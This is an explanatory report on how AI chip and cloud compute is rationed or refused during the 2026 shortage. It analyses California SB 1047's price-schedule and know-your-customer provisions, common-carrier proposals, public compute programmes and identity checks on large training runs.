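# Access to AI chips and cloud computing on published terms: can rationing and refusal rules be checked?

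## Who decides who gets AI compute, and what would published terms change?

Compute is the processing power that trains and runs AI models. It comes from specialised chips, mostly graphics processing units (GPUs). A company that needs a lot of compute has to buy these chips or rent them. Renting remote servers, storage and networking is called infrastructure as a service (IaaS).

A few companies sell AI chips, and a larger number of providers rent them out. Each decides who gets compute through its own access terms, which cover prices, eligibility, order of priority and grounds for refusal. These terms matter little when supply is plentiful, but in a shortage they can determine which companies train a model this year. Outsiders see only part of them. Governments have added their own terms, mostly by telling companies which customers to refuse. Some laws and proposals would go further and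 require companies to publish their terms and follow them. A disappointed customer or a regulator could then check a decision against a written rule, though the supply of chips would not increase.

### From the chip maker to the customer

Nvidia, the US company that leads the market in AI chips, designs its chips and leaves most of the manufacturing to TSMC in Taiwan. Server makers such as Dell and Supermicro build the chips into servers. A data-centre operator houses and powers the servers, and a provider rents them out; often one company does both. In the quarter to 25 October 2026, Nvidia's data-centre business took in $107.6 billion, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (2026). Of that, $60.1 billion (56%) came from hyperscalers, the handful of very large cloud companies such as Microsoft, Google and Amazon. The rest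 came from industrial companies, other enterprises and smaller AI clouds, called neoclouds.

Resellers, brokers and marketplaces stand between some providers and their customers, and a provider may itself rent computing capacity from another company. A customer can therefore lose out because of a decision made three companies up the chain. *Sold Out*, from the newsletter aicentral (2026), reports that Google pays SpaceX $920 million a month to use 110,000 Nvidia GPUs. It also traces the mid-2026 shortage up the supply chain. TSMC had sold all its capacity for a packaging step that every high-end AI chip requires. Samsung's chip-making division had put quotas on some production lines and served existing customers first. Google had told Meta in March that it could not supply all the capacity Meta wanted for running Google's Gemini models.

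Companies higher up the supply chain can also set the terms of those below them. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* summarises Financial Times reporting that Nvidia has told its cloud partners that at least 51% of their services must go to non-Chinese firms. Sales and regional teams reportedly passed on the instruction by word of mouth, and Nvidia has neither confirmed nor denied it. If the report is right, a provider in Singapore that turns away a Chinese customer may be applying Nvidia's rule rather than its own, and the customer could not find that rule in either company's published terms.

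### How providers sell capacity

The US law firm Morgan Lewis describes four standard ways to buy cloud computing in its note for customers, *Navigating Cloud Computing Contracts*. On-demand customers take whatever capacity is available at the moment and pay for what they use. Reserved instances commit the customer to particular kinds of machine for a longer term. Committed-use discounts lower the price in return for a promise to spend, but need not reserve any machines for the customer. Capacity blocks are the closest thing to a booking, because the customer pays in advance for a set number of chips on fixed dates.

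The largest customers negotiate their terms. In 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, leased the whole of SpaceX's Colossus 1 data centre, with more than 220,000 GPUs, according to Tom's Hardware's *Musk's Colossus 1 AI supercomputer's inefficient mixed-architecture design*. Even a customer this large got little security, since Musk said that the lease ran for only 180 days, with 90 days' notice, and that SpaceX had insisted on the short term, Inc. Russia reported, citing Reuters. SpaceX also kept the right to move the capacity elsewhere if demand rose sharply.

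Smaller customers usually have less to rely on. Many cloud agreements require the provider only to make "commercially reasonable efforts" to supply capacity, and give it broad rights to divide that capacity among customers and prioritize some workloads. According to Morgan Lewis' *Contracting for Cloud Computing Capacity*, such clauses can leave a customer with no meaningful recourse in a shortage.

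This is why a list price reveals little about who gets capacity, only what a customer will pay if the provider serves it. In July 2026, Microsoft executives said the company was so short of compute that it served Copilot, its own AI assistant, before customers of its Azure cloud, according to Business Insider reporting cited in *Nadella sets a condition for the AI boom on CNN* (Stanciuc, 2026). Azure's price list would not have shown customers that Copilot came first. Contract length can also determine who gets capacity. In late 2025, CoreWeave, a large neocloud, raised its prices by more than 20% and began asking smaller customers to sign for at least three years, up from one, according to a Wall Street Journal account relayed by Reporter.gr's *Καταναλώνουμε περισσότερη τεχνητή νοημοσύνη απ' όση μπορούμε να... παράξουμε*. A start-up with eighteen months of cash could be unable to commit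 to three years even if it could afford the hourly rate.

### How scarce compute was in late 2026

AI compute was very scarce for most of 2026. Renting one of Nvidia's Blackwell chips for an hour cost $4.08 in April, up from $2.75 two months earlier, according to a price index cited in The Decoder's *The AI industry is running out of compute* (2026). That spring, Microsoft's finance chief told investors that demand exceeded supply, and the company expected to remain short of capacity through the year (MarketBeat's *Microsoft Q3 Earnings Call Highlights* (2026)). By October, rents for the H200, an older Nvidia chip, were 160% above their January level, according to figures from the investor Andreessen Horowitz in Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight*. In late August, Nvidia signalled that its 2027 production could fall about $100 billion short of demand (Martin (2026), *What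 Nvidia’s Massive Supply-Demand Gap Says About AI Mania*).

Part of the market loosened in November. The Business Times' *Asia data centres sound out US clients to replace China demand* quoted an index on which the hourly rental price of a B300, one of the most advanced Blackwell chips, fell from $7.72 at the end of October to $7.19 in late November. A new US export rule had taken effect on 19 November, and data centres in Asia that had bought chips to serve Chinese tenants were looking for other tenants. Mint's *US closed cloud loophole for China* reported that sellers were seeking buyers for thousands of B300s. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* described "a sudden overhang of supply".

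SpaceX also cut its price for small clusters of Blackwell chips, from $15 or a little more per GPU-hour to between $10 and $12, according to a report by the research firm SemiAnalysis cited in Sen's *Elon Musk's SpaceX Slashes Nvidia Blackwell GPU Rental Rates*. *Cơn khát GPU AI có dấu hiệu hạ nhiệt* (2026), from the Vietnamese outlet CafeF, reports that analysts at New Street Research saw the cut as bringing small customers closer to what Anthropic and Google already paid under private contracts, not as a collapse.

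The shortage had eased somewhat but had probably not ended. Even after its fall, the B300's rental price was 58% above the $4.55 of a year earlier, and Azure grew by 48% in the September quarter despite delays at some outside suppliers (Wheatley (2026), in *Microsoft's stock rises on solid earnings and revenue beat*). The price figures are more reliable for direction than for level, because the B300 index comes from Liquid Compute, a start-up that is building an exchange for compute, and SpaceX was quoting small customers about twice the index price for comparable chips. Variation between providers matters more than the average to a customer who is told there is no capacity, since one provider may have none while chips stand idle in another's data centres.

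### "Not yet" and "not you"

When demand exceeds supply, a rationing rule decides who comes first or how much each customer may have, so some customers wait or get less than they asked for. A refusal rule identifies customers or uses that a company must or may turn away. The two are easy to distinguish on paper, but they can look exactly the same in a sales desk's correspondence with a customer.

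Suppose a start-up asks a provider for 2,000 chips for 90 days from 1 March and offers the list price. Nine days later it gets a short email saying there is no capacity for those dates. Every chip may be under contract, or the provider may be keeping 2,000 free chips for its own chatbot, or it may have given them to a bigger customer that asked a week later and signed for three years. All of these are rationing, though the start-up might object to the order of the queue. But if the chips are free and will stay free, the email is a refusal. A compliance officer may have seen that a fund in Hong Kong owns a tenth of the start-up and told the sales team to let the request lapse, or the start-up may compete with an AI company in which the provider holds shares.

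If another 10,000 chips arrived in the provider's data centre tomorrow, a rationed customer would move up the queue, but a refused customer would still be turned down. Nobody outside the provider can run that experiment, but an examiner with access to the provider's records could do something close to it by looking for a later request of the same size and dates that the provider accepted.

The provider has good reason to prefer the vague answer. "No capacity" requires no justification and gives the customer nothing to dispute. The start-up may wait for months, wrongly believing it is in a queue. It also cannot correct a mistake it has not been told about. For example, the fund may have sold its stake last year. Musk said in the autumn of 2026 that SpaceX could rent out many times as much compute if it accepted every request, according to CafeF. His remark does not show how many requests SpaceX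 lacked the chips to fill and how many it did not want to fill.

Some terms fall between a price and a refusal. Tom's Hardware reported that one source told CNBC of a proposal that Moonshot, a Chinese AI company, pay 30% to 50% more upfront than a non-Chinese customer would. If such a demand is high enough, it has the same effect as a refusal.

A provider can apply a refusal rule only if it knows who is asking. In a know-your-customer (KYC) check, the provider verifies who a customer is, who owns it and what it wants the service for, both before and while supplying the service. The practice comes from banking. The US Bank Secrecy Act of 1970 required banks to keep records and report certain transactions so that investigators could trace illicit money, and the USA PATRIOT Act of 2001 also required them to verify the identity of anyone who opens an account. Proposals for identity checks on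 large training runs would apply the same practice to compute.

Rules of this kind usually apply only above some size, so they need a unit.

- **FLOP.** A FLOP is one floating-point operation, a single piece of arithmetic such as a multiplication, and the total number of them gives the size of a training run. If each of the start-up's 2,000 chips can perform 1,000 trillion operations a second and averages 40% of that speed for 90 days, the run comes to about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP.
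- **TPP.** Total processing performance is the export-control score for a chip's speed: its peak rate in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. At 16 bits each of those chips scores 16,000, and the aggregate TPP of all 2,000, which is simply the sum, is 32 million.

TPP measures what chips can do, so a seller can work out the TPP of an order before delivery. The FLOP of a training run depends on how the customer uses the chips afterwards.

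### Three claims that a check could test

A provider that says it follows published terms is claiming that the terms are public, that it applies them the same way to similar customers, and that it gives any customer it refuses a reason and a way to contest the refusal.

Anyone can check that a document exists, but it is harder to establish whether it contains all the terms, as Nvidia's reported 51% rule shows. Sellers can also be stricter than the written rule. According to Mint's summary, the November export rule concerns data centres that provide "substantial" computing capacity to Chinese customers. Yet chip sellers soon warned neoclouds that they could buy no GPUs if any of the capacity went to Chinese clients, according to CNBC reporting cited in Leon's *Nvidia Sellers Cut Off Cloud Providers That Rent Even a Single GPU*. A provider that read only the government's text would have misjudged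 its chances of buying chips.

Published terms that promise like treatment for like customers have to state which differences between customers matter. Otherwise, a provider could claim that any two customers are different. Google and a ten-person start-up may want the same chip in the same month, but Google will take a hundred thousand of them and is unlikely to go bankrupt, and few people would call a volume discount unfair. The terms also have to state whether the provider's own products wait in the same queue as customers. Microsoft could publish a rule that Copilot comes first, apply it without exception and pass a test of like treatment even if the rule is bad, because the test measures only consistency.

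A provider's promise to explain refusals helps only the customers it admits to refusing. If it records the start-up's request as unmet because of a shortage, the start-up is owed no explanation and has no refusal to appeal. A check limited to declared refusals would miss such cases, which are the ones that most need checking.

### Why people want published terms, and where the aims conflict

One aim is safety oversight. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) argues that compute is an unusually good means of governing AI. Large clusters are hard to hide, chips can be withheld, unlike published algorithms, quantities of compute can be measured, and few companies make the hardware. Governments could use compute to see who is building powerful systems, steer resources toward beneficial uses and enforce prohibitions. The co-authors disagree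 about which of these measures would be desirable. The paper also warns of dangers including threats to privacy, leaks of commercial secrets and excessive concentration of power, and it recommends procedural safeguards for every control.

National security controls rely on the same physical facts for a narrower purpose, to keep advanced chips and remote use of them from rival states. Exporters can learn from the published rules what they may do.

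Fair competition is a separate concern. In *Computational Power and AI*, Vipra and Myers West (2023) describe a supply chain in which one or a few firms control each critical point, and scarcity strengthens firms that also sell their own AI products. They point to non-discrimination rules, which governments have used before against monopolies over critical infrastructure. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, at one stage addressed both safety and fairness to customers by combining customer checks with a public price schedule.

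The aims conflict once somebody has to write the terms. A competition authority would want few grounds for refusal and equal treatment for everyone else, whereas an export control treats customers differently based on their location or ownership. Steering compute toward beneficial uses also means favouring some customers over others. A safety check requires customers to describe what they are building, and they may have to describe it to Microsoft or Google, which sell competing products. Precise public thresholds help honest customers plan but also show smugglers how large an order they can place without attracting attention.

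Publishing prices can weaken competition when there are only a few sellers, because each can see what the others charge and may find it easier to keep prices high. This objection applies much less to the order of priority or the grounds for refusal, which are the terms the start-up with the nine-day-old request knows least about.

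## Which laws and proposals would make providers publish their terms?

The clearest attempt to make providers publish their terms was section 22605 of California's SB 1047, which state senator Scott Wiener introduced in February 2024. The bill mainly set safety duties for developers of the largest AI models, but the 3 July version of the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024) also required anyone who operated a large computing cluster to post a "transparent, uniform, publicly available price schedule". It barred operators from "unlawful discrimination or noncompetitive activity" when they decided price or access.

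Legislators deleted section 22605 in August, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the rest of the bill in September. Some legal scholars would go further than that section and regulate cloud companies as common carriers, which must serve everyone who asks on reasonable terms. Public computing programmes already publish their rules for choosing users, though they control much less compute than the large cloud companies.

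### What section 22605 would have required

The Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), an analysis prepared for an April hearing, reports that Wiener's stated aim was to give small start-ups the same opportunities as larger companies. Economic Security California Action, an advocacy group that co-sponsored the bill, argued that Amazon, Google and Microsoft controlled access to both cloud computing and large models. The group said these companies also owned businesses above and below those points in the supply chain, so they could offer some competitors better deals than others. To show the gap between buyers, the committee quoted a Washington Post report that Meta aimed to acquire 350,000 GPUs, while Stanford's natural language processing group had 68.

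The duty applied only to very large clusters. The machines had to be linked by a network faster than 100 gigabits per second, be usable for training AI, and have a theoretical capacity of at least 10²⁰ operations per second. Reaching that capacity would take 100,000 of the chips the start-up in the earlier example wanted, at 1,000 trillion operations per second each. Fewer could have been enough, because chips work faster on less precise numbers and the bill did not specify a precision. SpaceX's Colossus 1, with 220,000 GPUs, would easily have qualified, but many smaller clouds would not have.

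The bill's price duty applied however little compute a customer used. Its separate KYC duty, in section 22604, applied only when a customer used enough compute to train a "covered model", meaning one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations at a cost above $100 million. The start-up could have relied on the posted price even though its planned run of about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP would have been too small to trigger the identity check.

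The price schedule had to be uniform "at a given level of quality and quantity", so an operator could have kept its volume discounts. Two customers who each wanted 2,000 chips of the same type for 90 days should have seen the same price. It is less clear whether the operator could have charged one of them a different price for a three-year contract. A longer contract buys more chip-hours, so the operator could have called it a different quantity.

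The schedule was also "subject to the developer's terms of service". The phrase fits the first half of section 22605, which imposed the same price duty on developers that sold access to covered models. In the second half, which covers clusters, it looks like a drafting mistake, since a cluster operator need not be a developer. If a court had read the phrase to mean the operator's own terms of service, the operator could have kept any grounds for refusal in those terms.

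Operators could have given public bodies, academic institutions and non-commercial researchers free, discounted or preferential access, but would not have been required to. Start-ups were not among these groups. Cloud companies often give start-ups free credits to win their business, and under section 22605 an operator might have had to stop doing so or offer the same credits to every customer buying the same amount.

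### What section 22605 left out

An operator could have complied with the price duty and still sent the start-up a one-line email saying it had no capacity. Section 22605 did not require operators to give a reason for a refusal or an order of priority in a shortage. It also left open whether an operator's own products had to wait in the same queue as customers, so Microsoft could have posted one Azure price for everybody and continued to serve Copilot first.

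A uniform price might even have made unexplained choices about access more common. When an operator has more requests than chips, it can normally charge more to customers who will pay more. If a rule makes it charge everyone the same but doesn't cover whom it serves, it can raise the posted price or choose between customers on some other basis, such as who will prepay or who is a long-standing client.

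The ban on discrimination covered access as well as price, but it applied only to "unlawful" discrimination, so a customer would have had to identify some other law that the operator had broken. The bill did not define "noncompetitive activity", which might have covered an operator that withheld chips from a rival AI company. Economic Security California Action told the committee that the bill "disallows price discrimination". That fairly describes the uniform price schedule but overstates what the access rule would have done.

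The section would also have been hard to check. The bill would have required operators to keep records of their customer checks for seven years and give them to the Attorney General on request, but only for actions taken under section 22604. It required no such records of quotes, refusals or the order in which operators served requests. Its audit clause covered developers' safety duties, not prices. Anyone could have read the posted price schedule, but only an investigation with access to contracts and emails could have established whether customers paid those prices.

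Only the Attorney General could have sued an operator over section 22605, not a customer that had been overcharged or refused. The remedies also fitted the section badly, because legislators had evidently designed the penalties with dangerous models in mind. The penalty for a first violation was capped at 10% of the value of the compute "used to train the covered model", but an operator might overcharge a start-up when no covered model was involved. Injunctions were available only where a covered model had caused harm or posed an imminent risk. The Attorney General could still have sought damages or other relief that a court thought appropriate.

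### Why the legislature removed it

The price duty was a side issue in a bill about catastrophic risk. *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), a June analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, covers the customer checks, the whistleblower protections and a planned public computing cluster in its opening overview, but doesn't mention the price schedule until item 18 of the detailed summary.

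On 23 July, Anthropic (2024) asked the chair of the Assembly Appropriations Committee to delete section 22605. The company called it "unrelated to the primary goal of preventing catastrophic risks" and warned of unintended consequences for the AI and cloud markets, without describing any. It also wanted to delete the KYC duty, which it said duplicated federal requirements. Anthropic had a direct interest because it sells access to its models and would have had to post uniform prices for any that counted as covered models.

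In *Re: Anthropic's suggested SB-1047 amendments*, a contributor to the online forum LessWrong, who was not a lawyer, complained more specifically that the section seemed to force anyone with a large enough cluster to sell access to it, even a company that had never rented out a chip. The wording gives this reading some support. The part of section 22605 about models applied to a developer "that provides commercial access", but the part about clusters had no such limit. Meta, for example, might have had to post a price for a cluster it had built for its own use. Legislators could have fixed this by adding the same limit to the part about clusters, so the problem was a reason to amend the section rather than delete it. The contributor also dismissed the section as a favour to Economic Security California Action, but offered no evidence for that.

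The Appropriations Committee approved a set of amendments on 15 August by 11 votes to 3, according to BillSponsor's legislative tracker, *California Senate Bill 1047*. The only stated reason for dropping the price duty comes from Nathan Calvin, who was a lawyer for the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, another co-sponsor of the bill. He wrote in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* that Wiener had removed it after feedback from "startups and larger companies about unintended consequences of the provision as drafted". Calvin was well placed to know, but he did not name the companies or explain what they feared. Start-ups were among those who objected, even though the section was supposed to help them. They may have worried about losing free credits and private discounts, but Calvin's overview does not confirm this.

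The final text, which the California Legislature passed on 28 and 29 August, omits section 22605, so operators would not have had to publish prices. It kept the KYC duty, which would have required them to ask large customers who they were and what they wanted the compute for. In a letter to the governor on 21 August, Anthropic wrote that many of its amendments had been adopted and many others had not, and that the bill's benefits now probably outweighed its costs. The company got the change it wanted on prices but not on customer checks. Its request may not have caused the deletion, since Calvin described feedback from several companies.

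Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. The requirement to publish prices had been removed six weeks earlier, so the veto was not a judgment on it. A year later he signed a narrower successor, SB 53, the California Legislature's *Artificial intelligence models* (2025), which did not restore the requirement.

### Treating cloud companies as common carriers

A common carrier is a business that has to serve anyone who asks, on reasonable terms and without unfair preferences. Courts first applied the idea to ferries and innkeepers, and legislators later applied it to railways and telephone companies. A cloud company that was a common carrier could still turn customers away, but it would need a recognised reason, such as a lack of capacity or a legal prohibition. Most companies need no reason, because US antitrust law generally lets a business choose its customers. There are narrow exceptions,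 but a start-up that needs chips within months could spend years in court trying to rely on one.

The legal scholars Tejas Narechania and Ganesh Sitaraman argue in *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that a few companies dominate several layers of AI production, from chips to cloud computing to models. They propose that governments use the tools they developed for railways, telephones and electricity. These include a duty to treat customers equally and structural separation, which would stop a company that controls one layer from competing with its own customers in another. Vipra and Myers West, of the AI Now Institute, drew on the same history.

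An equal-treatment duty would let Microsoft keep both Azure and Copilot, but somebody would have to check that it did not favour Copilot on Azure. Structural separation would bar it from owning both, so Azure's owner would have much less reason to favour Copilot. Separation needs less day-to-day checking but is far more drastic, and Microsoft would lose whatever it gains from building its cloud and its AI products together.

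Railway law also shows how a common-carrier rule can deal with shortages, which section 22605 did not attempt. The Interstate Commerce Act of 1887 required US railways to publish their rates, give ten days' notice of increases and avoid undue preferences. Publishing rates did not settle who got wagons in a shortage. Railways divided scarce coal wagons among mines according to how much each mine could produce. The Illinois Central did not count wagons carrying coal for its own locomotives, so a mine that sold coal to the railway could get more than its share. The Interstate Commerce Commission, the federal regulator, ordered the railway to count them, and the Supreme Court upheld the order in 1910.

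A cloud regulator would similarly have to decide whether the chips a provider uses for its own chatbot count towards the provider's share. If they didn't, the provider could follow the sharing rule and still keep most of its capacity for itself. But cloud capacity is harder to divide than coal wagons. A mine that gets 80% of the wagons it needs can ship 80% of its coal, while a company that gets 80% of the chips it needs may have to delay or redesign a training run.

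Common-carrier status would still allow safety and export controls. Railways could refuse dangerous cargo, and a cloud company could refuse customers the law barred it from serving. Vaguer refusals, such as turning away a start-up because its ownership seemed suspicious, would cause conflict because a common carrier would have to defend them under a published rule.

### Objections to published, uniform prices

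Large contracts are hard to put on a price list because few of them are alike. When Anthropic leased all of Colossus 1, no other customer was buying the same product, so there was no price to compare with Anthropic's. Smaller orders differ too. For training, 2,000 chips on one fast network are worth more than 2,000 scattered across several buildings. An operator could also favour one customer by defining a tier so narrowly that only that customer qualified.

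The Staggers Rail Act of 1980 let US railways sign individual contracts with shippers, but required them to file the contracts with the regulator and make a summary public. A cloud law could similarly require providers to post prices for orders up to a certain size and file larger contracts confidentially. The start-up's order would probably be small enough for the posted price. Competitors would not see what Anthropic paid, but the regulator could check whether the provider gave Anthropic something it had denied to a comparable customer.

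Another objection is that uniform prices would discourage investment. A company often needs a large customer to commit before it starts building a data centre, and it offers that customer a low price in return for sharing the risk. If other customers could demand the same price later, the company might offer a smaller discount and build less. This objection is strong against a law that fixes prices or ignores when a customer committed, but weaker against section 22605, which set no maximum price. But the section should have stated whether an early commitment or a long contract justified a lower price.

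Compute prices also change quickly, as Blackwell rents did in early 2026. If an operator could change its price schedule only once a year, the schedule would soon be badly wrong. But customers would have little protection if the operator could change it at any moment, because it could raise the posted price when a disfavoured customer called and lower it again the next day. Section 22605 required no notice of changes. A dated archive of past prices would at least let an examiner detect this afterwards, and it would cost almost nothing to keep.

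The most serious objection is that public prices can help competitors keep prices high, and there is good evidence for this from another industry. In 1993 the Danish competition authority began publishing the prices that ready-mixed concrete producers actually charged, to help buyers find better deals. Within a year prices had risen by 15–20%. Albæk, Møllgaard and Overgaard, in *Government-Assisted Oligopoly Coordination?* (1997), concluded that the most likely cause was weaker competition between producers. In 1996 the US Federal Communications Commission decided to stop long-distance telephone companies from filing public tariffs, partly because the tariffs could help the companies coordinate.

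The Danish authority published the prices customers actually paid, including discounts. Cloud companies already publish list prices, but their rivals cannot see the discounts that large customers negotiate. In a market with few sellers, a seller often uses secret discounts to take business from a rival without starting a price war. Section 22605 would have made such discounts much harder to give, because the list price would have become the real price for each quantity. Unlike cloud computing, concrete is a simple local product, so the size of the Danish price increase is a poor guide to the effect on cloud prices. But three large companies hold such a strong position in cloud computing that the risk of higher prices is hard to dismiss.

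California has since made it illegal for companies to use shared pricing software to coordinate prices with competitors, under a 2025 law, AB 325 (*Building a Tech Economy That Works for All Californians*, 2026). Such a ban would help less against companies that read one another's public price lists and adjust their own prices. A better safeguard would be for providers to publish their order of priority and grounds for refusal but report prices privately to a regulator. Section 22605 did almost the reverse, since it required operators to publish prices but did not cover priority or reasons for refusal.

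### How public programmes choose their users

Public computing programmes cannot just sell to the highest bidder, so they have to write down who may apply and how they will choose. SB 1047 would have created one such programme, CalCompute. The April version of the bill left the details to state consultants, who were to devise "a process for deciding which projects will be supported" and what each would receive. CalCompute would probably have been exempt from the bill's price duty, because the bill defined a "person" as an individual, company or other nongovernmental group.

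The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that supported SB 1047, warned the Senate Judiciary Committee that private donations to CalCompute would probably come from the large technology companies the bill was meant to regulate, and could give those companies influence over CalCompute. It recommended limiting donors' role. Published selection criteria would not reveal a donor's influence if the donor had helped to write them. SB 1047 did not become law, but SB 53 set up a consortium to create the CalCompute cluster, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection.

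Several national and regional programmes are further along. The start-up's request for 2,000 chips for 90 days, or 4.32 million GPU-hours, shows how differently they ration compute.

- **United States.** The National Science Foundation launched a pilot of the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) in January 2024, using capacity from federal agencies and companies such as Nvidia and Microsoft. It was open to US researchers and educators at universities, non-profits and public bodies. Small businesses could apply if they held federal grants. A start-up funded only by private investors could tell from the eligibility rule that it did not qualify.
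- **European Union.** EuroHPC, which runs Europe's shared supercomputers, opened its AI Factories to companies in 2025 through three routes. Newcomers could get a small trial allocation, first come, first served. More experienced users could apply through a fast lane for up to 50,000 GPU-hours, and larger requests went to expert evaluation. The start-up's request would be about 86 times that limit.
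- **United Kingdom.** The AI Research Resource includes Isambard-AI, a supercomputer in Bristol with 5,448 Nvidia chips. Researchers and companies apply through calls that set out what the assessors will look for. The start-up would need more than a third of the machine for three months.
- **India.** The government asked private providers to bid to supply GPUs through a national portal, and required those that joined to match the lowest bid for each type of chip. It published the resulting rates and offered eligible users a subsidy of up to 40%.

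India's portal is the closest of these to the uniform price schedule in section 22605. The government secured a common price as a buyer. Providers accepted that price in return for access to subsidised customers, and they could still charge what they liked elsewhere. This partly avoids the investment objection, because no provider had to join, but it also means the common price protects only the customers and projects the government chooses to support.

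The other programmes give their compute away or charge little for it, so their main rules are about eligibility and priority. Some of these rules are easier for an applicant to check than others. The start-up knows that it has no federal grant or that it wants more than 50,000 GPU-hours. To check a first-come, first-served rule, it would also need to know when other applicants had asked. Expert scoring is harder still to check. The start-up might know that the assessors valued innovation and technical quality, but it would need its own scores, the reasons for them and the score needed to succeed to tell whether the assessors had applied those criteria fairly.

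## How would identity checks on large training runs work?

The version of SB 1047 that reached the governor kept its know-your-customer (KYC) requirement but dropped its pricing requirement. Large customers would have had to tell providers who they were and what they wanted the compute for, but providers would not have had to give them a price list or explain a refusal.

A year earlier, Egan and Heim (2023) had proposed a fuller version of this check in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*. They wanted the US government to make providers run bank-style identity checks on anyone using enough compute to train a frontier model, meaning one of the most capable of its time. Export controls stopped some Chinese organisations from buying advanced chips, but they could still rent them, and US cloud companies did not have to check who their customers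 were. Egan and Heim argued against a blanket ban on renting to China because a provider can switch off rented compute at any moment, which a seller cannot do with an exported chip.

Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024), in *Governing Through the Cloud*, extended the idea to AI regulation in general. They give providers four roles: securing the models and data on their machines, keeping records, verifying what customers tell them, and enforcing rules by limiting or cutting off compute.

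### The steps of a check

Suppose an AI company asks a US provider for 100,000 chips for six weeks, and each chip can perform 1,000 trillion operations a second. At 40% of full speed, the chips would perform about 1.5 × 10²⁶ operations, which is above SB 1047's threshold of 10²⁶.

The provider first has to notice that an order is large. This is usually easy, because orders worth tens of millions of dollars go through sales staff, and developers want their chips together on one fast network. It is harder when a customer starts small and keeps adding chips. Egan and Heim suggest that the provider add up the chip-hours it bills such a customer and set warnings at 50% and 80% of the threshold. A customer that reached the threshold without passing the check would lose access.

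Next, the provider would establish who the customer is. It would collect proof of incorporation, a tax number and the names of directors and senior managers, then check them against government registries. It would also identify each beneficial owner, a person who controls the company or owns at least 25% of it. In the earlier example, a Hong Kong fund owned 10% of the start-up, so nobody behind the fund would count as a beneficial owner unless they had substantial control of the start-up in some other way. A compliance officer could still turn the start-up away, but could not say that the 25% rule required it.

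The 2023 proposal lists an unclear source of funds as one of the warning signs, because payments can reveal an owner who is hidden in the company documents. The provider would also ask what the compute is for and whether the customer will sublet any of it.

The customer's stated purpose is the hardest answer to verify. Training a model and running a finished one for millions of users can both occupy tens of thousands of chips, and providers normally promise not to look at customers' code or data. The provider can compare the stated purpose with the number of chips, the network between them and the length of the rental, and its meters may show whether later use is consistent with that purpose. The provider may be fairly confident that a customer could train a large model, but much less confident that it intends to.

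Finally, under the 2023 proposal, the provider would report customers that match a "high-risk" profile set by the government. The profile might include strong links to a country of concern, or being on the Entity List, the Commerce Department's list of foreign organisations that need a licence to receive controlled US technology. The provider would have to refuse a reported customer only if a separate rule required it. Egan and Heim recommended one such rule, a ban on supplying above-threshold compute without a licence to organisations on the Entity List.

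They also wanted providers to record every decision to supply or deny compute above the threshold. The record was meant for investigators, but an examiner could use it to check whether a provider had treated two similar customers alike. Heim and colleagues describe measures milder than a complete cut-off, such as slowing a customer's access while the provider asks questions, and say that enforcement should include an appeals process.

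### When a run crosses the threshold

Real training runs do not keep chips fully busy, so assume 40% utilisation again. The smallest cluster that SB 1047 covered, at 10²⁰ operations per second, would then reach the threshold in

10²⁶ ÷ (10²⁰ × 0.4) = 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days.

The warnings at 50% and 80% would come after about 14 and 23 days. A provider that waited for the second warning would have less than six days to trace the customer's owners, possibly through several countries. The start-up's 2,000 chips would need almost four years to perform the same number of operations.

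A provider bills for time and may not know how much of the chips' computing capacity a customer has used. If it assumes the chips ran at full speed, the cluster appears to cross the threshold after 11.6 days. This method never misses a run that crosses the threshold on that cluster, but it flags many customers too early. A provider that assumes 40% of full speed could miss a customer whose engineers reach 50% on the same chips. The counting method therefore needs to be published along with the threshold, or two honest providers could treat the same customer differently.

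The count also depends on whether the threshold applies to a model or to a customer. Developers run many experiments before the final training run, and Egan and Heim note that total computing use may be two to four times what the final run needs. A company could use 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations to produce a model whose final run took 4 × 10²⁵, and so cross the threshold if it applied per customer but stay well below it if it applied per model.

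SB 1047 also required the training to cost more than $100 million. At 40% utilisation, chips of the speed assumed here need about 69 million chip-hours to perform 10²⁶ operations, so the cost exceeds $100 million if each chip rents for more than about $1.44 an hour. Faster chips need fewer hours, so their hourly rent would have to be higher to reach the same total.

Any fixed compute threshold becomes outdated. The 2023 paper cites an estimate that training compute doubles every six to twelve months. At that pace, the largest runs become 8 to 64 times larger in three years, and the check catches a growing number of ordinary customers. But better algorithms let a developer get the same abilities from less compute and stay below the threshold. Both papers recommend reviewing the threshold regularly. SB 1047 would have required a state agency to update its threshold by regulation every year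 from 2027.

### Two legal texts compared

In January 2024 the Department of Commerce's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024) proposed a national system of customer checks. It came from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce agency that runs export controls, and rested on two presidential orders. Executive Order 13984, from January 2021, addressed foreign hackers who rent US servers, attack from them and move on before investigators arrive. Executive Order 14110, from October 2023, added large AI training runs and foreign resellers.

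| | SB 1047, section 22604 | Commerce proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Who faces a check | Any customer, US or foreign, using enough compute to train a covered model | Every foreign customer, however small |
| What the provider collects | Identity, business purpose, payment details, email, phone | Name, address, payment details, email, phone, internet addresses |
| Beneficial owners | Not mentioned | Anyone with substantial control or at least 25% |
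| Records | Kept for seven years | Kept for two years after the account closes or was last used |
| Reports | Records go to the Attorney General on request | Foreign customers' large training runs, within 15 days |
| Resellers | No specific rule | US resellers count as providers, and foreign resellers need their own checks |
| Cutting off supply | Provider must be able to shut down the customer's models | Provider must say when it will refuse or close an account, and Commerce may order bans |

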